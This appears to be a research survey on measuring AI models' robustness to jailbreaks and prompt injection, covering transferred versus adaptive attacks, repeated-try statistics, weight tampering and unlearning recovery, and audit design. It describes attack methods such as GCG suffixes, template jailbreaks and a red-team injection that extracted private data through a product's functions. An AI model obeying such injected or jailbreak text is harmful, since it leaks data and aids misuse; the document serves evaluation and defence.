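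Spotlighting, one of the defences, puts special markers around trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it, so that the model is less likely to follow injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an AI agent reads messages and uses tools. The fixed attack was a template that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack was an evolutionary search with up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

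| Model | Fixed attack, no defence | Fixed attack, Spotlighting | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The largest change, from 1% to 99%, is on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to resist prompt injection. That training mostly explains the 1%, since the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. Neither defence did much against the adaptive search, which typically needed 37 queries when it succeeded.

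The fixed template also couldn't show whether Spotlighting helped GPT-5 Mini, because it never worked on that model, with or without the defence. The adaptive attack suggests that Spotlighting did help. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time, but they didn't test this.

The results cover 32 combinations of model and defence, including models with no defence. In 18 of these, the fixed attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. Against those 18, the adaptive search succeeded 76% of the time on average, and never less than 47%. Against the other 14, it averaged 95%. The combinations that resisted the fixed attack were therefore somewhat more resistant to the adaptive search, but far less than one would expect from their low scores.

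### How far the result reaches

The automated attackers had advantages that an outsider often lacks. When the researchers attacked filters, for example, the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The human participants had less help. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them which defence was in place, if any. The study compared people with the search on 29 scenarios. The search broke 69% of them, while the participants together still broke all 29. The best individual who tried all 29 broke 75%.

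Only one of the twelve defences faced a gradient attack. It adds computed text to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks, and GCG run directly against it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Even so, Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and note that expert humans routinely do better. So when a transferred suffix fails, the tester learns that a method that often fails even with full access to the target also failed without that access.

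Later studies found the same pattern, though not always on the same scale. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on the small open model Qwen3-4B, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did best against fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new injections for each defence, raised the attack success rate against a defence called DRIFT from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.3% to 1.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5, but DRIFT still stopped most attacks.

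Some defences hold for reasons that don't depend on which attacks a tester tried. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent plans its steps before reading any untrusted text, because injected text can't change the plan and the attack would fail in most of their scenarios. Such systems can do only a limited range of tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on models that held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while program code that checked each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This success may not carry over to jailbreaks, because it is much harder for a program to recognise harmful advice than to find a known secret.

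An adaptive attack can also fail without showing that the system is safe. *RAISED* (2026) tested an attack that learns from the target's responses, but against most combinations of model and defence the attack never scored above zero, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, and claims only that its own defence resists fixed attacks.

### Attacks that need no weights

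An attacker whose suffixes fail can switch to a method that doesn't use a source model. Luo and Han tested one such method, SequentialBreak, which hides the request in a ready-made template, such as a list of questions or a game. SequentialBreak had 36 tries per request, while transferred GCG suffixes had 15. SequentialBreak rotates through three templates and GCG through five suffixes, so the study also gives success rates after one try with each template or suffix. The table shows the percentage of requests broken.

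| Attack | Tries per request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred GCG | 5 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Transferred GCG | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| SequentialBreak | 3 | 81.8 | 15.7 |
| SequentialBreak | 36 | 98 | 60 |
| Plain request | 36 | 8 | 6 |

The larger budget explains much of the 60% on Claude Sonnet 4 but not the difference between the two attacks, because SequentialBreak with three tries already did far better than GCG with 15. Someone who judged these two models by transferred suffixes would have concluded that both were robust, even though an attack that anyone could copy succeeded on most of the same requests.

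Attacks that need no weights aren't always stronger. MultiJail, which translates requests into nine other languages, never worked on either model in 36 tries. SequentialBreak was also tested on newer models with a different set of requests. It worked on 99.5% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only 7.5% of those to GPT-5.4-mini, where ReNeLLM's rewording worked on 52%. Any single attack can give a misleadingly low success rate, whether or not it was developed using another model's weights.

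### What repetition does to a small success rate

An attack that works on 2% of independent tries has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries (1 − 0.98^50) and a 95% chance in 149.

Those figures are right for a request that really does work 2% of the time. But a published rate of 2% is usually an average over many requests, some much easier than others. Tries at the same request are then correlated across the test set. If the first try fails, the request is probably one of the harder ones, so the next try will probably fail too. If request r succeeds with probability p_r on each try, the expected share of requests broken after N tries is:

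ASR after N tries = average over all requests of [1 − (1 − p_r)^N]

These four invented test sets all have an average success rate of 2% per try:

| How the 2% is spread | After 50 tries | After 500 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request works 2% of the time | 64% | 100% |
| Half work 4% of the time, the rest never | 44% | 50% |
| A tenth work 20% of the time, the rest never | 10% | 10% |
| 2% always work, the rest never | 2% | 2% |

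Applying the simple formula to the average gives the figures in the top row, which are the highest possible for a given average. The figures are lower when successes cluster on a few easy requests, because more of the extra tries go to requests where an attack has already succeeded.

Real results can be close to the bottom rows. In Luo and Han's tests, plain requests to Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3.54% of tries. If each try had independently had that chance of success, about 94% of requests would have succeeded at least once in 80 tries, but only 9% did. So the nine requests that succeeded did so on about 39% of their tries, while the other 91 never did. Some of the 91 might still succeed with more tries, because a request that works 1% of the time has a 45% chance of failing 80 times in a row.

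The correlation is less reassuring when the attacker changes the attack between tries. A request that never works when asked plainly may work when reworded. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that adaptive attacks need not have a fixed success rate. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the simple formula predicts.

If the prompt stays the same and neither the model nor the defence involves any randomness, 50 tries also produce the same answer 50 times and reveal no more than one try would. To check for this, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct answers to each request, taking the median and dividing it by the number of tries. In that study's main experiments, the result was between 0.97 and 1.00, so nearly every try produced a new answer.

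Success is harder to predict for numbers of tries that nobody has run. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own unknown success rate and assumes that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes an estimate of this type that extrapolates from 100 tries to 1,000. It also disputes earlier findings that success follows a power law in the number of tries, and argues that an apparent speed-up at high numbers of tries may come from the limited size of the test sets. Because the shape of the curve is disputed, a low success rate after 100 tries is an unreliable guide to the rate after 1,000.

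More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. According to Nguyen and colleagues, if the judge wrongly counts a share f of failed tries as successes, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K tries is 1 − (1 − f)^K. With f at 1% and 50 tries, this is about 40%, so a system that never gave a harmful answer would appear to have failed on four requests in ten. High attack success rates after many tries therefore need checking as carefully as low rates after one.

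### What low transfer does rule out

The case for taking low transfer seriously is that many attackers have little skill or patience, and they need neither when public attacks work. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked unchanged. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons.

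A system that resists public attacks forces the attacker to find a new one. This takes skill and usually many queries to the target, which gives the provider time to notice and suspend the account. But the protection can be modest. When Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

Attacks can also be cheap. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models for which its tests found universal jailbreaks, at under $300 each. Knowing the cost of an attack is more useful than knowing whether old suffixes still work, because it shows how much an attacker would have to spend.

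Public attacks are also only a sample of those that exist. A guest on CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* discussed jailbreaks found on small open models that transferred directly to frontier systems. This anecdote doesn't establish a success rate, but it is a reason not to assume that every attack from an open model will fail because the published ones do.

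### The gap in capability

Evidence also suggests that attackers of a given ability do worse as their targets improve. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. They fine-tuned the 22 attackers to remove their refusals, then had them try 50 HarmBench requests using four methods that imitate human red-teamers, including PAIR and Crescendo. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 tries at a request worked.

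Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Attackers with higher scores broke more requests, and success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. The study expresses the gap as a difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

Here a is the attacker's exam score and t the target's, both as fractions. The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. For the typical target, the fitted curve is:

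ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

To forecast how human red-teamers will do, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a person would score 89.8% on the exam. Putting that into the curve gives:

| Target's exam score | Gap | Predicted success within about 25 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 2% |

If this is right, low success rates on the most capable models aren't just a result of poor testing, and attacks by people will keep getting harder. But no people took part in the experiment, and four automated methods don't cover everything a person might try. As the study acknowledges, people also reuse a trick on many requests once it has worked on one. The forecast is also sensitive to small differences in exam score at the top of the scale, where a three-point difference cuts the predicted rate from 11% to 2%.

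Robustness depends on more than capability. Four early Llama models, including all three sizes of Llama 2, were much more robust than their exam scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Later Llama models followed the general trend, so a more capable model from the same developer isn't necessarily harder to break.

The bigger problem with relying on low transfer rates is that attackers improve too. A suffix from 2023 stays the same while models advance, which may partly explain why it works less often on new ones. Panfilov and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that GCG works less often on larger models in the Qwen2.5 family. But a person can use the latest open model to write attacks, and every stronger release narrows the capability gap between the attacker's model and systems already in service. The researchers therefore advise providers to retest deployed systems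 whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out.

### The latest public red-teaming results

Recent models resist human attackers most of the time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results from competitions in which people attack anonymised models for prizes. Across the 24 models in the round from November 16 to 27, 2026, the attack success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

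Gray Swan also runs private tests with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. One attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chances were 2.9% and 6.2%. These rates are low, but they are for single attempts. Even at a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 independent attempts, although the real number could be much higher if the successes cluster on a few easy goals.

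The tracker's totals for 26 models show how much the success rate depends on the attacker. Participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so a long conversation that ends in one success lowers the rate. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever broke a model, so most would have concluded from their own attempts that the models were safe. Those who did break one averaged about 133 successes each.

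## What can testers learn from access to the weights?

With a model's weights, testers can search for attacks using gradients, alter the model's internal activations, and retrain it to see whether it still has abilities its developers tried to remove. Outsiders can't do any of this. The results are directly relevant to risk when attackers could also get the weights or a close copy. If the weights stay secret, these tests mainly reveal weaknesses that outside tests miss, and researchers disagree about how much those weaknesses matter.

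### The case for giving auditors access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs can find failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. Gradients make the search faster and more effective. They also help testers find attacks that a person would almost never think of, such as gibberish suffixes.

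The gradient-based part of this case has weakened since 2024. Casper and colleagues pointed out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from open models, but computed suffixes now mostly fail on recent commercial chatbots. Their argument also drew on image classification, where, as Nasr and colleagues recall, gradient methods that need little computation broke defences far more effectively than any person could. Such methods don't have that advantage over people when the target is a language model.

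Casper and colleagues also object that black-box auditors can't study a system's filters separately from its model. But auditors can do this without the weights if they can query the model with its filters off.

Being able to retrain a model is a stronger reason to want its weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared attacks through the input with tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or activations. They applied eight methods of "unlearning" to Llama-3-8B. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that someone could misuse. Including copies saved during training and one model released by another team, they had 65 models. They attacked each with five input methods and six tampering methods, then gave it a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology,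 on which random guessing scores about 25%.

The table shows the scores for the original model and for four of the unlearning methods.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps, on no more than 128 examples, restored most of the knowledge that representation rerouting seemed to have removed. An auditor who tested only inputs would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. That is too little training to teach a model so much biology, so the knowledge was probably still there. TAR resisted fine-tuning best, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often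 had trouble producing fluent text.

### The case for copying real attackers

Other researchers think that testers should concentrate on what real attackers do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security staff therefore haven't prioritised defences against computed attacks. In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues reported searching a public database of AI incidents and finding none that involved gradients.

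One study examined a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a smaller sample, attackers had used old tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

However, the sample contained only pages on which the detector was unsure, so it would have missed any page that someone had optimised until the detector confidently passed it. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded in the talk that they could not yet prove the claim in their title.

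Their argument about effort is more persuasive. Attackers choose the method that works with the least effort, but researchers usually measure effort by counting queries, which leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise.

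In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's red team also reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the testers wrote the same instructions on a picture. In another operation, the team used hand-written prompt injections to discover a product's internal functions and generate a script that called them, then ran the script to extract private data. Testers who only searched for suffixes on the model would have missed this attack, because it depended on the software around the model.

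Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, also note that researchers often study models in isolation, though in practice models are part of larger systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients or easily query it, and they can't change network traffic as freely as they can change the pixels of an image.

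### How each side answers the other

The strongest reply to Casper and colleagues is that black-box tests examine the system people use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes this point and adds that more limited access poses less risk to the developer. But it treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and does not settle when auditors need more access.

To address the worry about leaks, Casper and colleagues propose ways to give auditors access without handing over the weights. A developer could run auditors' code on its own servers and return only the results. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock version of the model. They could also work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Even so, some results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and designing an interface that is both flexible and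 secure remains an open problem.

Che and colleagues argue that tests should do more than copy real attackers, just as a structure should withstand more than the load its builders expect. Past incidents show which attacks took few resources and were noticed at the time, but a provider also has to prepare for attackers who will have better tools.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Simple attacks give a better idea of what is likely to happen to a service soon, while tests on the weights show what could happen if circumstances change. Microsoft's experience is a good reason not to start with gradients, but it doesn't show that a model would be safe if someone could retrain it.

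### When attackers also have the weights

Gmail uses Magika, a small neural network that identifies the type of each attached file, to help choose the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika's weights, and Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that Gmail was running the published version. They adapted GCG to alter bytes inside malicious files.

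Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time, and researchers showed that such files could get past Gmail's whole detection system. The attack didn't have to transfer, because the public model and the production component had the same weights. Google has since deployed a hardened version. A well-resourced attacker needs to change 50 bytes to fool it 20% of the time. That figure assumes Google keeps some details of the new version secret.

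The attackers in this case were researchers working with Google's permission, and they agree that criminals have very rarely used gradients. Still, attackers usually can't get the weights of a production system's model, and Google lost that protection when it used a published model.

When a company releases a chatbot's weights, attackers hardly need suffixes. They can fine-tune the model to comply or remove its refusal direction, a technique called abliteration. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing models against such changes, describes both methods as increasingly accessible. It also notes that the best open models are only several months behind closed ones, whose developers have warned that their models may be crossing dangerous thresholds. A low GCG success rate is therefore weak evidence that an open model is safe. Yet Che and colleagues report that Meta's published accounts of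 its red-teaming for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not mention tampering attacks.

Stolen weights create the same risk. A thief gets the model without the provider's filters or account monitoring, so a low attack success rate on the live service is then only weak evidence of safety.

Keeping the weights secret also doesn't fully protect a model if customers can fine-tune it through the provider's interface. Che and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples jailbroke GPT-3.5. Tests that fine-tune the model therefore apply directly to such a service, unless the provider reliably screens customers' training data.

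Some attackers may have only a close copy of the target, such as the public model a company built its product from. How useful the copy is depends on the access gap, which is how much better the attacker could do with the target's own weights. Two papers from late 2026 measured this gap for speech recognition and image classification.

### The access gap in speech recognition

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech recognisers from public models, then added faint noise to recordings to make the recognisers mistranscribe them. They measured the damage by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

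Without a defence, noise computed on the public parent raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Nafez and colleagues then developed a defence that trains the new model on attacks computed partly on the parent. The table gives results for the defended models, averaged over two recognisers and two languages, Polish and Portuguese.

| Where the attacker computed the noise | Word error rate | Access gap |
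|---|---|---|
| No attack | 17% | – |
| The public parent | 26% | 32 points |
| A copy trained with the same defence on other recordings | 45% | 13 points |
| A copy trained with the same defence on the same recordings | 49% | 9 points |
| The target itself | 58% | – |

Attacks built with the defended models' own weights raised errors by 41 points, while attacks from the parent raised them by 9. The defence blocked the attacks it was trained to block, but much of the underlying weakness remained. A tester who used only the parent's attacks might conclude that the defence had nearly solved the problem.

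The closest copy differed from the target only in the random choices made during training. Attacks developed on it still fell about 8 to 9 points short of the white-box result in all four combinations of recogniser and language, so training twice in the same way doesn't produce exactly the same weaknesses. But an attacker with such a copy could cause about four-fifths of the extra errors a white-box attack caused, so keeping the weights secret offered only modest protection.

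These gaps may not carry over to chatbots. Any transcription error counted as damage in the attack, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of answer. Gradient search also works better on sound and images than on text.

### The access gap in image classification

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could recover a network's weights by measuring the power a device uses while running the network. They simulated the measurements without noise, which makes the attacker's task unrealistically easy. Their main target was an image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights.

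The recovered weights were not all exact, but the copy classified images about as accurately as the original. Altered images computed on the copy also fooled the original about as often as images computed with the exact weights, so there was essentially no access gap. Images computed on a separately trained classifier fooled the original less often. Recovering the weights took 5,000 simulated measurements under one assumption about how power consumption reveals them, and 20,000 under another.

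Even when the researchers recovered only the early layers and retrained the rest, attacks from this partial copy transferred better than attacks from a classifier trained from scratch. Transfer improved as they recovered more layers.

These results don't show that stealing weights through power measurements is practical. On a deeper, 21-layer classifier, recovery was still incomplete after 200,000 noise-free measurements and more than $5,000 of computing. With realistic noise, recovering even the first layer took more than ten million measurements. Commercial chatbots are far larger than any of these networks.

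In both papers, having something close to the target's weights was more useful than knowing how it was trained. A thief with a slightly damaged or compressed copy of a chatbot might therefore be able to attack it almost as well as someone with the original. Nobody seems to have tested this on a commercial chatbot.

### When a white-box search finds nothing

A gradient search that finds no attack can mean that the model is robust or that the search didn't work. Gradient masking makes the two hard to tell apart. Suppose a defence rounds every input value to the nearest whole number before the model receives it. At 2.3, a tiny change in the input has no effect, because the rounded value stays at 2. The gradient is zero, so the search has no direction to follow. But raising the input to 2.6 changes the rounded value to 3, which might be enough to change the model's decision, so the model may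 still be vulnerable even though the search found nothing.

This mistake was once common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and broke seven of them with attacks designed to get around the misleading gradients. An attacker can do this by computing the gradient through a smooth substitute for the step that blocks it, as Rando and colleagues did to attack Chameleon with images.

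Testers can check a search for attacks on an image classifier by removing the limit on how much the attacker may change the image. An attacker who can replace the whole picture can always change the classifier's answer, so a search that still fails is faulty. A negative access gap is another sign that the search may be faulty.

Gradient search is unreliable on language models even without gradient masking. A provider that runs GCG on its own model can therefore miss attacks despite having full access, and if it finds none, that access may lead it to trust the result more than an outsider's.

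### When an attack matches no possible input

Tests on activations can mislead in the opposite direction by finding weaknesses that no user could exploit. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and represents each as a vector of 4,096 numbers. A user who writes 20 tokens can choose only from those 128,000 fixed vectors. An attack on the vectors themselves can freely set all 81,920 numbers in those 20 vectors, and an attack on deeper layers can create activations that no text would produce.

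Success in such a test shows that the model can give the harmful answer from some internal state, but not that any prompt leads to that state. For example, when Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from 13 chat models, they showed what someone with the weights could do. That experiment doesn't establish whether a chatbot's users could get the same answers through prompts.

Casper and colleagues value these tests for a different reason: a model that withstands attacks on its activations should also withstand attacks through its input. The logic rests on two inequalities:

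best possible text attack ≤ best possible internal attack

attack the tester found ≤ best possible attack of the same kind

If internal attacks can make every change that a text could cause, the best internal attack is at least as strong as the best text attack. However, a tester's search may not find the best attack of either kind. A text attack that the tester finds therefore sets a minimum for how vulnerable the model is to text, but an internal attack doesn't necessarily set a maximum, because a stronger one may exist. If the tester's internal attack succeeds 30% of the time, the best text attack could do better or worse.

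| Test | What success establishes | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the live service | Someone can get past the model and its filters together | Whether a better attack would work, and how robust the model is without filters |
| Gradient search for a text attack | Some input breaks the model, though filters might stop it | Whether the search missed an input that works |
| Change to the activations | Some internal state leads to a harmful answer | Whether the search missed such a state |
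| Fine-tuning | Someone who can retrain the model can get the answer | Whether longer or better-chosen training would work |

In practice, fine-tuning comes close to providing a maximum for how well input attacks can do. On 64 of the 65 models that Che and colleagues tested, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five input attacks. Fine-tuning also matched or beat an attack that the UK's AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning is therefore a useful cautious estimate, but the exceptions show that it isn't a guaranteed maximum.

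The estimate is also very loose. For seven of the eight unlearning methods, the best tampering attack raised the biology score to between 57% and 71%, while the best input attack reached only 27% to 39%. If the weights stay secret and customers can't retrain the model, the tampering scores greatly overstate what users could extract with the input attacks tested.

Milder tampering was better at showing which models were more vulnerable to input attacks. Models that revealed more knowledge after the researchers removed some of the models' weights, or fine-tuned them on harmless text, also tended to reveal more under input attacks, including the secret one. But when Che and colleagues used four test results to predict how well the most effective input attack would work on each model, including tampering tests in the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results only from 0.77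 to 0.83.

In a smaller experiment on jailbreaks, fine-tuning again tended to do better than input attacks. The experiment included only nine models, too few to establish whether the models most vulnerable to tampering were also the easiest to jailbreak with prompts. All the models in both experiments came from Llama-3-8B, so the relationship could be different in larger commercial models.

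## How should providers and auditors test?

Providers and auditors should run four tests: attacks transferred from other models, attacks adapted to the system, white-box attacks on the model alone, and attacks with one layer of the system switched off. Each test supports a different claim, so a report shouldn't merge the results into one score. An auditor with just a public account can run only the first two, which leaves the model's own robustness unknown. Six large American companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but the promise doesn't specify how demanding the audits must be.

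### Four tests and what they can show

In the table, "full system" means the service as customers use it, and "bare model" means the same model without filters or hidden instructions.

| Test | Who can run it | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer test: attacks computed on other models, tried on the full system | Anyone with an account | How often these particular attacks work on this version |
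| Adaptive test: attacks adjusted to the full system | Anyone with an account, though the provider's help makes the test stronger | An attacker with this skill and budget can break at least this share of requests |
| White-box test: attacks computed on the bare model | The provider and testers it admits, or anyone if the weights are public | At least this share of requests has some input that breaks the model |
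| Layer test: the same attacks with one layer at a time switched off | The provider, or testers for whom it switches layers off | How many of these attacks get through only when that layer is missing |

The transfer test takes the least work, but an attack may fail simply because it is weak. The tester can check by trying the same attacks on an open model that is easy to break. If they fail there too, their failure on the commercial system shows very little. The attacks should come from several source models, including the target's closest open relative. Some should be readable, because gibberish suffixes now fail on most recent commercial chatbots.

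Nasr and colleagues describe a loop for the adaptive test: propose attacks, score the results, select the best and update the method that proposes the next batch. They consider a defence broken if any version of this loop defeats it. That is a sensible standard for a published defence, but a provider also needs to know how often its system fails and how much effort each failure takes.

Researchers disagree about how large the attacker's budget should be. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the defence's strength rather than the attacker's limits. Luo and Han instead give every attack in a group the same limited number of queries, because queries cost money and can get the attacker caught. A tester can serve both purposes with one long run by recording the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000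 tries.

Gradient search alone is unreliable, so the white-box test should combine several methods and include the attacks from the transfer test. The testers should also fine-tune the model if customers can do so or if the provider plans to release the weights.

The tester can run the layer test without the weights, using only a private copy of the service on which the provider can turn off the input filter, the output filter or the hidden instructions. The provider can also set the filters to record what each would have done with the same message, without blocking anything.

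### An audit of 200 requests

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot with the provider's cooperation, using 200 harmful requests and the same number of tries for each. The table shows how many requests each kind of attack succeeded on. All the figures are invented.

| Attack | Bare model | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred | 12 (6%) | 0 (0%) |
| Adaptive | Not run | 30 (15%) |
| White-box | 150 (75%) | Not run |

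Transferred attacks succeeded on 12 of 200 requests against the bare model and on none against the full system, so the surrounding layers probably stopped all 12. If the layers had no effect, a 12-to-0 split would occur only about once in 2,000 audits. But only those 12 requests tested the layers, because the other 188 failed on the bare model. Layers that let 22% of such attacks through would still stop all 12 about 5% of the time.

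On the bare model, white-box attacks succeeded on 150 requests and transferred attacks on 12, so the access gap is at least 69 percentage points. The model is highly vulnerable to anyone who has the weights, and testing only with attacks transferred from other models would miss most of that vulnerability. The provider should treat the secrecy of the weights as one of its main safeguards and should not sell unfiltered access to the model.

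On the full system, transferred attacks succeeded on none of the requests, while adaptive attacks succeeded on 30. The adaptive result is the most urgent finding, because an attacker needs only an account to do the same. Given the sample size, the true success rate of adaptive attacks is probably between 10% and 21%. The provider would have missed this problem if it had relied on the transfer test.

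It is tempting to compare the 150 white-box successes with the 30 adaptive ones and conclude that the filters stop 80% of attacks. That would be a mistake, because the two tests differ both in what the attacker could see and in which layers were present. To separate these effects, the provider can replay the 150 successful white-box attacks with different layers in place:

| Configuration | White-box attacks that still work |
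|---|---|
| Bare model | 150 |
| Full system | 6 |
| Full system without the input filter | 48 |
| Full system without the output filter | 15 |
| Full system without the hidden instructions | 8 |

The full system stops 144 of the 150 attacks. Removing only the input filter lets 42 more through, removing only the output filter lets 9 more through, and removing only the hidden instructions lets 2 more through. These add up to 53, if we ignore random variation between tries. The remaining 91 attacks still fail when any one layer is removed, so at least two layers can stop each of them.

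The provider now knows that only the input filter stops 42 of these attacks, so that filter is the most important layer to strengthen or back up. The six successes on the full system don't measure what a determined attacker could achieve, because nobody adapted these attacks to the filters. The adaptive test had already succeeded on 30 requests against the full system.

All these figures still need a baseline. If plain requests, given the same number of tries, had succeeded on 10 of the 200 against the bare model, the transferred attacks would have added only two.

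### What zero successes out of 200 means

A result of 0 in 200 doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. The usual upper limit is the highest rate that would still give no successes 5% of the time. If each request has the same chance p of breaking, independently of the others, the limit solves:

(1 − p)^200 = 0.05

If 200 independent requests produce no successful attack, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a success.

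The limit applies only to this set of attacks, with this number of tries, on requests like these. In the same audit, adaptive attacks succeeded on 15% of requests, ten times the limit for transferred attacks.

Even for transferred attacks, the 1.5% limit may be too low. Test sets often contain near-duplicates, as AdvBench does. If the 200 requests were 50 requests in four wordings each, and all four wordings always gave the same result, the limit would be about 5.8%. The judge can also miss successes. If it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, as the panel behind the AI Security Leaderboard did, the limit would rise from 1.5% to about 1.9%.

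### What an outsider has to leave open

An auditor with only a public account would have found the 0 and the 30 but not the 12 or the 150. From those two figures, the auditor could conclude that the system can be broken, but not whether the model refused the transferred attacks or a filter blocked them, which layer needs work, or what would happen if someone stole the weights.

An outsider may not know which model produced an answer. Anthropic explains in its system card (technical report) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Fable 5 has classifiers that look for cybersecurity requests. When they detect one, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. Someone who tried suffixes on cyber requests to Fable 5 might be measuring the robustness of Opus 4.8.

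Results can also depend on where the tester sends requests. Anthropic reports in the Mythos 5.1 system card that the safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its public chat site, improved how the model handled harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. A tester who uses the API without those instructions is testing a different system from the one on claude.ai.

An outside auditor should therefore limit the conclusion to the service that was tested. The auditor can support a claim such as "Our adaptive attacks broke 15% of requests through the public app," but can't conclude that the model is well aligned, even if every attack fails.

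### What a report should state

A reader can't interpret a success rate without these details:

- The source models, with their versions and any known relationship to the target, such as a shared parent model.
- The testers' access, including whether they knew which defences were in place, saw filter scores or had accounts exempt from bans.
- The number of tries per request, and how many were different prompts. The report should also give the settings for randomness and answer length.
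- The judge, with its error rates against human readers on answers from this system.
- The baseline rate for plain requests with the same number of tries.
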